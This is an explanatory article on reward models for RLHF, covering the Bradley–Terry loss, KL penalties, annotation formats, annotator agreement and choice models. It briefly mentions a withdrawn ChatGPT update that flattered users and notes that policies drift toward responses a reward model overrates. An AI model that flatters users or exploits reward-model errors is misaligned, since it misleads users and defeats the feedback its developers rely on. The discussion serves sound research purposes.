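# Choosing loss functions and reward models for learning human preferences

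## How a machine learns preferences from choices and ratings

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that fits a scoring function to people's choices or ratings, in order to estimate how much people would like something that nobody has judged yet. Its best-known use is training chatbots. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can compare two answers and say which they like better. Developers collect many such judgements, train a model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

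### The procedure from start to finish

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which merely continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people whose choices or ratings become training data. The annotators wrote answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, which gave a passable starting model. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the annotators ranked four to nine responses (the outputs that people compare or rate) at a time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking is a quick way to gather comparisons.

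The team trained a reward model on these pairs. The model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to estimate how much people would like the response. They built it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single score.

The last stage needed no human labels. The policy, which is the model that produces the responses, answered prompts from a set of about 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. A policy trained on the score alone can drift towards odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate, so the team also charged it for moving away from its starting model. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy's training maximises the average of

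r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The average of the log ratio is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and so engineers call the charge a KL penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began. (The released InstructGPT models also had some ordinary text mixed into this stage, to limit losses on standard language benchmarks.)

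Annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and they preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the pipeline as a whole works, but much weaker evidence for the formula that turns picks into scores, because GPT-3 had no reward model.

### From a hidden score to a pick

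A reward model outputs scores and annotators supply picks, so the developer needs an assumed rule that connects the two, called a choice model. The standard one starts from random utility. Suppose that responses A and B have hidden scores a and b. When a person looks at them, she perceives each score plus some random noise, from inattention, mood or a misread sentence, and she picks whichever total is larger. She therefore picks A whenever

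a + noise on A > b + noise on B

or, rearranged, whenever the noise on B minus the noise on A is smaller than a − b. The probability of that event depends only on a − b, the score gap. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write it as F(a − b), where F is an increasing function that runs from 0 to 1 and encodes what the noise looks like. If the noise follows a normal curve, F is the cumulative normal curve. Other shapes give other choice models.

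The usual assumption is that the noise on each response is independent and follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the chance of a draw below t is exp(−e^(−t)). It has one great convenience, which is that the algebra comes out clean. Write g for the score gap and fix the noise on A at some value t. Then A wins if the noise on B is below t + g, which has probability exp(−e^(−t−g)). Averaging over all values of t, with the substitution u = e^(−t), leaves the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−g))) over u from zero to infinity, and that integral equals 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). So

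P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The function 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) is the logistic function, written σ(g). The score gap g is the logarithm of the odds that a person picks A.

Gumbel noise is only one way to derive the Bradley–Terry formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several independent motivations for the model and proves that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of paired comparisons by an explicit measure. This proof makes the model a sensible place to start, but it isn't evidence about how annotators choose.

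### The loss, and one example worked through

Training needs a penalty to minimise, the loss function, and the choice model supplies one. Take a comparison in which the annotator picked A. The reward model gave that pick a probability of σ(a − b). If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of such terms, one per comparison. The best-fitting scores are the ones that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so each comparison contributes

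loss = −log σ(score of the picked response − score of the rejected one)

This is the negative log-likelihood. Some papers write it as log(1 + e^(−gap)), and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the two forms are identical.

This is logistic regression on the gap between the two responses' scores. The outcome is 1 if the annotator picked the first response and 0 if she picked the second. The gap is the only predictor, with a coefficient fixed at one and no intercept. If the score were a weighted sum of measured features, such as length and number of factual errors, any statistics package could fit the weights by regressing picks on the differences in those features. A reward model uses a neural network instead of the weighted sum.

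Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person picks A 73% of the time. If the annotator picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If she picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The table gives the corresponding figures for other gaps.

| Score gap (A minus B) | Chance of picking A | Loss if A picked | Loss if B picked |
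|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Suppose ten people judge the pair and seven pick A. The average loss is lowest when the predicted chance of A is 70%, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, so a gap of 1 is slightly too large. If all ten pick A, no finite gap is best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Only the limits of the network and the training time keep the gap from growing further.

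Pairs from one ranking share responses, so the independence assumption does not hold for them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, their reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together, which also saved computation because the network processed each response only once.

### What comparisons fix, and what they leave open

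Comparisons determine the differences between scores but not the zero point of the scale. If we add 5 to both scores in the example, A has 7 and B has 6, but the gap is still 1, so the prediction is still 73% and both losses stay the same.

For language models, this freedom extends to a separate constant for each prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a recipe prompt and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to a tax law prompt would fit the data exactly as well. More generally, for a prompt x and response y, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) have the same loss for any function c. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) gives the general condition for placing items on one scale: a chain of comparisons must connect them all. No such chain connects responses to different prompts. In the paper's example, a taste test of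 four versions of a product, nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but tasters had compared each of them with the first, which was enough to place all four on one scale.

A trained network still gives every prompt some general level of score, which comes from the network's starting weights and the way it generalises. No comparison tests that level. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by the annotators averaged zero, but they used the same shift for all prompts, so any differences in level between prompts remained.

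For the final policy this matters less than one might fear. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, at least if the policy can take any form: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. The ideal policy therefore depends only on reward differences within a prompt, which the comparisons measure. But c(x) does matter if a developer discards responses that score below a fixed threshold, because the threshold will be stricter for some prompts than others.

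The same solution shows how strongly β governs the outcome. Take two responses that were equally likely under the starting model, with a score gap of 1. At β = 1 the best policy gives the better-scored one 73% of the probability that the two share. At β = 0.1 the odds are e^10 to one, about 22,000 to one. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow in this way when a policy optimises against it. (They use β for the inverse quantity, so in their notation a larger β lets the policy drift further.)

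The unit of the scale is also a convention, set by the assumed spread of the noise. People who choose more erratically produce smaller fitted gaps between options, even if they care just as much about the difference. Some choice models account for this by multiplying the gap by a rationality coefficient, k.

Ratings can fix the zero point of the score scale, which comparisons cannot, because each rating applies to a single response. Lambert describes outcome reward models, mostly for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, whose training data mark each solution as correct or incorrect. The loss is again logistic, but it applies to the score itself instead of the gap between two scores, so a score of zero means a 50% chance of being correct, whatever the prompt. With ratings from 1 to 7, a developer could fit the score directly to the rating, for instance by least squares. This also fixes the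 zero, provided that annotators mean the same thing by a 5.

### Where the formula came from

The idea that choices are noisy readings of a hidden quantity dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He noticed that an observer who judges the same pair twice may give two different verdicts. So he supposed that each specimen produces an inner reaction that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and that the observer reports whichever reaction is stronger. He spaced his scale so that the fluctuations followed a normal curve, and he noted that the scale's origin "is arbitrary". He thought it was safe to extend the method from one observer to a group if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features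 of the specimens.

Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952, with taste tests in mind. In a later account, Bradley calls the derivation heuristic and credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with having the same model for chess players in 1929. He also reports that the logistic model gives very similar results to Thurstone's. In the taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons, a check of the model's fit found no reason to doubt it. Bradley writes that the model usually fits well in his experience with food and consumer testing. Where it failed, one of the items often had a characteristic the others lacked. This is a reason for caution in applying the model to language models, whose responses can differ from each other in many ways at once.

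In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce provided a general basis for the ratio form, in which an option's probability of being chosen is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options, however many there are. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and Jacob Marschak to build statistical models of choice that economists could apply to real data. According to the Nobel Prize website's page *Daniel L. McFadden*, he developed conditional logit analysis in the 1970s, and one of its uses was to predict how many people would take public transport.

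*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the formula into modern reinforcement learning. The team trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's judgements of pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. A tie counted in the loss as half a vote for each clip, and the team dropped the pairs that people could not compare. A clip's score was the sum of its predicted rewards, and the loss was the Bradley–Terry loss with one correction. The team assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human error does not vanish even when one clip is far better, so the model never predicted a choice with more than 95% confidence. InstructGPT, which followed earlier work on summarising text, used the logistic loss without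 that correction. Lambert now calls the Bradley–Terry reward model the most common kind.

### The decisions along the way

To turn judgements into a reward model, a developer has to decide what to ask annotators, how to handle ties, which choice model to assume, which loss to minimise, and what kind of network should produce the score. The developer also has to decide how to weigh one goal against another, whether to use one score for everybody or a separate one for each user, and how to test the reward model before training a policy on it. Some of these decisions are easy to make without noticing. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when they collected training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in their final evaluations, and they fitted one score to all their annotators' rankings.

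## What to ask people, and how reliable the answers are

The form of the question limits what the training data can contain. If a person picks one response over another, the developer learns which one she prefers, but not by how much or whether she thinks either is good. Developers can ask for more than a choice, but this takes more time and introduces new kinds of errors.

| Form of question | What it reveals | Cost | Main distortions |
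|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two | Order | Reading two responses | Length and tone can sway the pick; picks can run in a circle |
| Pick with a strength | Order and a rough size | Slightly more time | People mean different things by "much better" |
| Pick or declare a tie | Order, and which pairs are close | Almost nothing extra | Some people call ties far more readily than others |
| Rank several | Order among all of them | A longer task, but many pairs from it | A response's rank can depend on what else is in the set |
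| Rate on a scale | Absolute quality | Reading one response | People use the scale differently; small differences vanish |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval of one response | One click | Users decide whether to vote at all |
| Behaviour (clicks, votes) | What people did | No extra effort | Position, timing and curiosity also drive behaviour |

### Ratings, picks and ties

The order implied by two ratings isn't always the order people give when they compare the responses directly, although ratings seem to offer the most information because they also measure how good each response is. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both kinds of feedback on the same responses and found conflicts. In one case, annotators comparing two responses favoured one for its density and found the other dull. The paper attributes the conflicts to systematic differences in what people focus on in each format,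 so using more careful annotators would not remove them.

Placing two responses side by side can magnify differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using language models as judges. They rewrote the response a judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, then asked the judge again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses, but in only 9% when it scored each one separately. In another test, the two responses followed their instructions equally well and the judges were allowed to declare a tie. They did so in only 2–7% of comparisons, although they gave the responses identical scores in 85–93% of cases when scoring them separately. The judges were four open models, so the figures may not carry over to people.

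A survey designer has to choose whether to allow ties. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert compares a five-point scale that has "about the same" in the middle to the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early Claude models, which has no middle option, so people must pick a side. People who are indifferent then choose almost at random, and nobody can later tell their answers apart from real preferences in the data.

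Asking annotators for more detail adds little time, because they spend most of their time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent about 419 seconds choosing between two long answers to a difficult query. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they spent 455 seconds, or 9% more. The percentage increase would presumably be larger for short answers.

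### Thumbs, clicks and votes

Annotators who compare two responses have instructions and are paid to read both, whereas users who click a thumbs-up have seen only one response and can't know whether another would have been better. Users also choose when to vote. If they vote mostly when a response delights or annoys them, the votes will contain little information about ordinary responses. They may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them, without checking whether it is right. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and named a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one likely contributor.

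Behaviour is even further from a considered judgement, because the person isn't trying to judge anything. Someone may click on a response because its opening intrigues her, or ask for another one out of curiosity. A developer who treats such acts as preferences has to assume these other causes don't matter. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which draws on Reddit and Stack Exchange, relies on this kind of assumption. It counts a comment as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has the higher score. The timing condition matters because an older comment has had longer to gather votes. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million comparisons of long answers, nearly all from this source, a scale that would be hard to match with paid annotation. But the votes come from whoever happened to read the thread, and readers upvote jokes as well as accurate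 answers.

Real users do know what they wanted, which is one advantage they have over hired annotators. Some products, such as ChatGPT, therefore combine the two approaches by occasionally showing a user two responses to her own question. The developer gets a direct comparison from the person who wanted the answer, although probably a hurried one.

### Why the plain pick became the default, and what it discards

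Pairwise choice became the usual format because annotators can compare two responses without agreeing on what a 4 out of 5 means, and because the standard Bradley–Terry loss needs only a winner and a loser. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" for training, even when annotators gave a graded answer, and stores any ratings separately.

This reduction discards how much people care. Suppose Ana and Ben compare two responses to each of three prompts and say how much they would each pay to get the better response instead of the worse one.

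| Prompt | Both pick | Ana would pay | Ben would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax question | A | $9 | $1 |
| A birthday poem | B | $1 | $3 |
| A limerick | A | $1 | $3 |

Ana and Ben make identical picks. Suppose a developer has two versions of a chatbot. One gives the better response to the tax question and the worse poems, and the other does the reverse. Ana gains $9 from the first version and $2 from the second, while Ben gains $1 from the first and $6 from the second, so they want different chatbots. The developer couldn't learn this from the six picks.

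Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a general version of this result for a single set of preferences. No algorithm that sees only picks can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, nearly everyone will reject a response that has an obvious spelling mistake or one that gives dangerous medical advice, so Bradley–Terry assigns a large gap in both cases. Most datasets also contain each pair only once, so they don't show how often people would choose one response over the other.

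Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for an improvement. Five annotators made more than 25,000 of these judgements and estimated that each took 6–10% longer than simply picking the better option. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the stated payments predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on picks. The test favours the payment model, because only that model was trained on the quantity being predicted, but it does show that the payments were more than noise. However, nobody paid real money, and rich and poor annotators may put different prices on the same improvement. To adjust for differences in price, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's answers by the standard deviation of that person's answers. This also removes any real difference in how much people care overall, and preserves only how each person values one improvement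 relative to another.

### Response time as a sign of strength

People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. Psychologists often explain this with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is stronger. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), response times add the most information to choices when preferences are strong. This makes sense because someone who picks A every time might prefer it slightly or strongly, and her response times can differ between the two cases. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that combining response times with choices clearly beat using choices alone on image-preference benchmarks.

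The evidence for text is weaker. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger gaps for the faster ones. Ranking within one annotator avoids confusing fast readers with people who have strong opinions. In simulations, the method needed only 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But on MultiPref, a real dataset of language model comparisons, response times didn't help. This may be because the recorded times included the time annotators spent stating preference strengths, filling in categories and writing justifications after they had decided.

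The same dataset contained two other signs of how strong a preference was. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was clear or slight raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair raised it by 3.0 points, and the model then needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary one. However, four labels per pair are expensive, and the comparison doesn't show whether spending the same money on new pairs would have helped more.

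### How often people agree

MultiPref is also one of the better datasets for studying disagreement, because most public datasets release only one combined label per pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels for MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and for Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this standard, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

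Raw agreement rates overstate how reliable annotators are, because two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A weighted version, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of responses from dementia-care dialogues and reached an unweighted kappa of 0.52.

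*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset of 40,476 pairs, has a weighted kappa of 0.89. Agreement figures depend heavily on whether the developer removed disputed pairs before calculating them, so this figure alone doesn't show that annotators have become much better. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to put them back to get their figure. A kappa from a filtered dataset measures agreement only on the pairs that were kept, so a developer who wants to know how much people differ needs the labels from before filtering.

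Allowing ties makes agreement rates harder to interpret. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas generated by language models, reports that two people gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time, with a wide margin of error (30–58%). People could pick either idea or call a tie, so some of the mismatches may be cases where only one person called a tie. That is a much milder disagreement than picking opposite winners, so the two kinds should be counted separately.

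People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rate was 74% for the 46 pairs where they had originally called one response much better and 59% for the 29 where they had called it slightly better, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

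If a person picks her usual favourite with probability p each time, independently, she gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals the 68% when p is 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4 under the Bradley–Terry model. A perfect predictor of her tastes would then match only 80% of her individual picks. The calculation is rough because it ignores ties and treats all pairs as equally close, but it suggests that a reward model with 75% accuracy on such data may be only about five percentage points below the best achievable accuracy.

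### Careless error and lasting disagreement

The same model can be used to tell noise from real differences in taste. If everyone shared one set of hidden scores and differed only through independent noise, two people would agree with each other as often as one person agrees with herself when asked again. When people agree with each other less often than that, the gap reflects lasting differences between them. Repeat questions should come after a delay, because people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. Memory-Aware Reward Modeling can't make this comparison, because each participant judged responses to her own questions.

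In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators did a related task, rating the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay and in reversed order, no rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between annotators was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators seem to have had fairly stable views but to have differed from one another, at least about meaning.

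Zhang and colleagues read a sample of diverging pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. A pair could have several causes. Response length was the most common, present in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%, respectively, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, which some annotators may miss or forgive, were a cause in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes.

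I would put this a little more cautiously if it came from reading the pairs alone.

Only repeated judgements by the same person can show whether that person would choose the same way again. Two people may disagree about which of two responses is better when the responses differ in length, but their disagreement doesn't show that either would repeat their choice.

In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. They later reviewed the explanations, including their own. A label was probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, and a real difference of opinion if she still defended it. This revealed many errors among the legitimate differences, though self-review missed some that only the other annotators' combined judgments exposed. In a case study of labelling, *From Ground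 Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that stable differences between annotators, such as how strictly they judged each other's labels, explained more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did. Neither paper studied preferences between chatbot responses, but the methods would carry over.

### An experiment with swapped choices

Repeating a question tests whether people choose the same way again. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone replaces the choice they have just made. The design comes from psychology experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice such swaps. Experimenters asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen the face they were given.

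Wu recruited 50 people online through Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. After each of 10 comparisons, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four of each person's 10 pages showed the response they had rejected. The pages had no A or B label and didn't show the other response.

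Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never did. One participant had chosen a response that referred to the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Justifications in trials where the swap went undetected were similar in length and timing to genuine ones, so asking for a reason is a poor check on whether an annotator paid attention.

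Participants' written justifications suggest that they sometimes remembered their original choice. The justification matched the response the participant had originally picked in 69 trials, matched the swapped one in 42, and was too vague to tell in 71. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed it and decided not to complain. Language models first coded the justifications, and Wu checked the content classifications by hand.

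The experiment is reported in a preprint and used one small online sample. Its interface also made swaps harder to spot than they would be in professional annotation tools, which often keep both responses on the screen. More importantly, the swap happened after participants had chosen. The experiment shows that people remember poorly which of two unfamiliar texts they chose and can readily defend the other one. It doesn't show that they would choose differently if asked again, and Wu leaves that test to future work.

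Participants also agreed with the existing labels on only 56% of pairs, against about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators on the same dataset. Wu takes this as a sign that many labels may be unstable. But an existing label is itself a single person's pick, and two people with perfectly stable but different tastes would also disagree. (Wu also flipped training labels deliberately, to see whether standard tests of reward models would reveal the damage.)

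### Planning the collection

More labels per pair give a better estimate of the majority view, but each added label helps less. If 70% of people prefer A, one label matches the majority 70% of the time, the majority of three labels does so 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84%. A developer who only wants average scores will often do better to use the extra labels on new pairs, since a reward model can pool noisy evidence across similar responses. But one label per pair doesn't show whether people disagree. A reasonable compromise is to collect one label for most pairs and three to five for a random subset, and to have the same annotators relabel some pairs after a few days. The subset should be random because pairs chosen for being difficult would exaggerate how much people disagree overall.

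Choices between closely matched responses are more informative in theory, but they are also more affected by carelessness and passing moods. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a choice gives about the score gap is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of picking the first response. This is 0.25 for equally good responses and about 0.02 for a gap of 4, so the model learns little from obvious pairs. It seems sensible to use mostly pairs with moderate gaps, plus a few obvious ones to catch inattentive annotators. Some pairs should also have similar length and formatting, so that the model can learn about content separately from style.

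Recording more than the winner takes little extra work. A developer can always reduce "much better" to a plain pick or drop the ties, but can't recover strengths or ties that were never recorded, and some loss functions need them. Ties made up 148 of the 821 usable judgements in Memory-Aware Reward Modeling. If response time might be useful, the software should record the moment of the pick separately from the time spent on later questions. It should also store which response appeared first, so that the developer can check for position effects.

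An anonymous code for each annotator is perhaps the most valuable addition. It lets the developer compare a person's answers with her own earlier ones, correct for how readily she says "much better", and find groups of people who want different things. Without it, the developer can't distinguish ten people with firm but opposing tastes from ten people guessing.

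## Choosing a model of how people choose

The Bradley–Terry model makes five assumptions about a person who compares responses. She has one fixed score for each response. Her chance of picking A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. She is equally reliable on every prompt, whether it asks for a limerick or a tax calculation. She never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Her odds of picking A rather than B stay the same whatever other responses are available. Some of these assumptions are plainly false, but whether the errors matter depends on what the developer does with the scores.

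### Similar options and the shape of the noise

Economists call the assumption about other options the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows from Luce's ratio form, in which people choose options in proportion to their strength. The standard counterexample is a commuter who likes driving and taking the red bus equally, and so does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. All three options have the same strength, so the formula predicts that she will drive only a third of the time. But she would presumably still drive half the time and split her bus trips between the two colours.

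This problem also affects comparisons of two responses, even though people see no third option, because the model uses some pairs to predict others. Suppose people compare response A, a copy of A with one misspelt word, and a very different response B. They pick A over B 50% of the time and the misspelt copy over B 48% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the copy 0.08 below A and predicts that 52% of people would pick A over the copy. But nearly everyone would pick A, because the misspelling is the only difference.

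The prediction fails because the model treats the noise on each response as independent. A reader who happens to be in the mood for A's style is also in the mood for the copy's, so her mood cancels out when she compares the two. Thurstone's original law had a term for this correlation, and normal noise makes it fairly easy to include. That may be worth doing for a dataset with many lightly edited versions of the same response.

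Switching from logistic to normal noise without the correlation gains little, because the two curves differ mainly at the extremes. At a gap of 8, the probability of picking the worse response is about one in 3,000 under the logistic model, but less than one in 700,000 under a normal curve scaled to match it at ordinary gaps. Tired annotators make mistakes much more often than that, so the logistic curve is, if anything, safer.

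### The coefficient k

The rationality coefficient, k, allows for people who pick the better-scored option more or less reliably:

P(A over B) = σ(k · (a − b))

When k = 0, a person picks at random, and as k grows, she comes closer to always picking the option with the higher score. (Many papers write β instead of k.) Most reward models leave k out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

Suppose an annotator picks A over B 90% of the time. Her odds are nine to one, and log 9 is about 2.2, so k times the gap must be about 2.2. Her choices fit a k of 1 and a gap of 2.2 as well as they fit a k of 5 and a gap of 0.44. This ambiguity is harmless if everyone has the same k, because k then only sets the unit of the scale. But suppose her k is 5, and a second annotator has the same gap of 0.44 but reads less carefully, with a k of 1. He picks A only 61% of the time. A developer who sets k to 1 for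 both will wrongly conclude that the first annotator's preference is five times as strong as the second's, when they differ only in how carefully they read.

The same confusion can arise between topics. Annotators who can't follow a proof will choose between two proofs almost at random, so the fitted reward gaps will be small even when one proof is right and the other wrong. The effect of KL-penalised training depends on the size of the gap relative to β, so the policy will change less on proofs than on limericks, which annotators can judge more easily.

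Why should the noise take this form at all? One answer comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume as little as possible beyond what is known. Suppose a developer knows only that a person's choices achieve a certain average score, somewhat below the best available. Many sets of choice probabilities p would give that average. The principle selects the most spread-out set, the one with the largest entropy, −Σ p log p. To find it, add a multiplier k for the constraint on the average score and another for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each p to zero. The result is

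log p = k · score + constant

so each probability is proportional to e^(k · score). With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a k in it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a derivation of this kind for a person who settles for an option that is, on average, within some distance of the best. The larger the distance, the smaller the k.

The argument justifies the formula for a developer who knows nothing else about people's errors. But developers usually know more, for instance that annotators tend to favour long responses, and the argument does not justify treating such errors as random.

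### Fixing k or fitting it

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to many types of feedback besides comparisons. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses among all the ways she could have done it, and someone who switches a robot off chooses that over letting it continue. Some of these choices are harder to get right than others, which is a reason to give each type of feedback its own k.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Simulated people with a known k gave feedback on routes through small grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The team inferred the reward with k fixed at 1, with k fitted to data, and with the true k. To fit k, the team gave the simulated people known rewards to pursue and checked how well they did, using four rewards and five pieces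 of feedback on each. When the feedback was very noisy, fitting k worked much better than fixing it at 1 and about as well as using the true k.

Setting k too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a person slips and picks an option whose score is 1 lower than the other's. The model gives this slip a probability of 27% at k = 1 but only 0.7% at k = 5, so fitting the model with the higher k will distort the scores heavily to make the choice more probable. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise developers who can't estimate k well to err on the low side.

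They also ran a study with seven real people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered comparisons through an easier interface. Fitting k improved the results from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The comparison result is weak evidence about chatbots, because comparing two routes on a coloured grid is much easier than comparing two long answers about tax law.

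Estimating k for chatbot annotators is difficult because the calibration needs a reward that the developer already knows. Asking the same question twice doesn't help, since repeated choices also reveal only k times the reward gap between the two responses. The developer can instead have all annotators judge the same pairs against a written standard, such as factual accuracy. If the developer assumes they are all trying to apply the same scores, differences in how consistently they do so give each person's k relative to the others'. This doesn't work when annotators judge by personal taste, because one who seems inconsistent might care less about the difference between the responses.

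### Regret and biased planning

Some alternatives to the default model change what the score measures. Christiano and colleagues scored a video clip by summing the rewards in it, which can misrepresent how people judge behaviour that is still in progress. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the model predicts an even split, but most people would prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal.

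The difference shows up in regret, which is the best total the robot could have achieved from the start of the clip, minus both the reward it collected in the clip and the best total still available at the end. The robot that walks towards its goal has a regret of 0, while the one that walks away has a regret of 4, because it has used two steps and needs two more to undo them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example with the same totals. The regret model keeps the logistic formula but replaces the summed reward with the negative of the regret.

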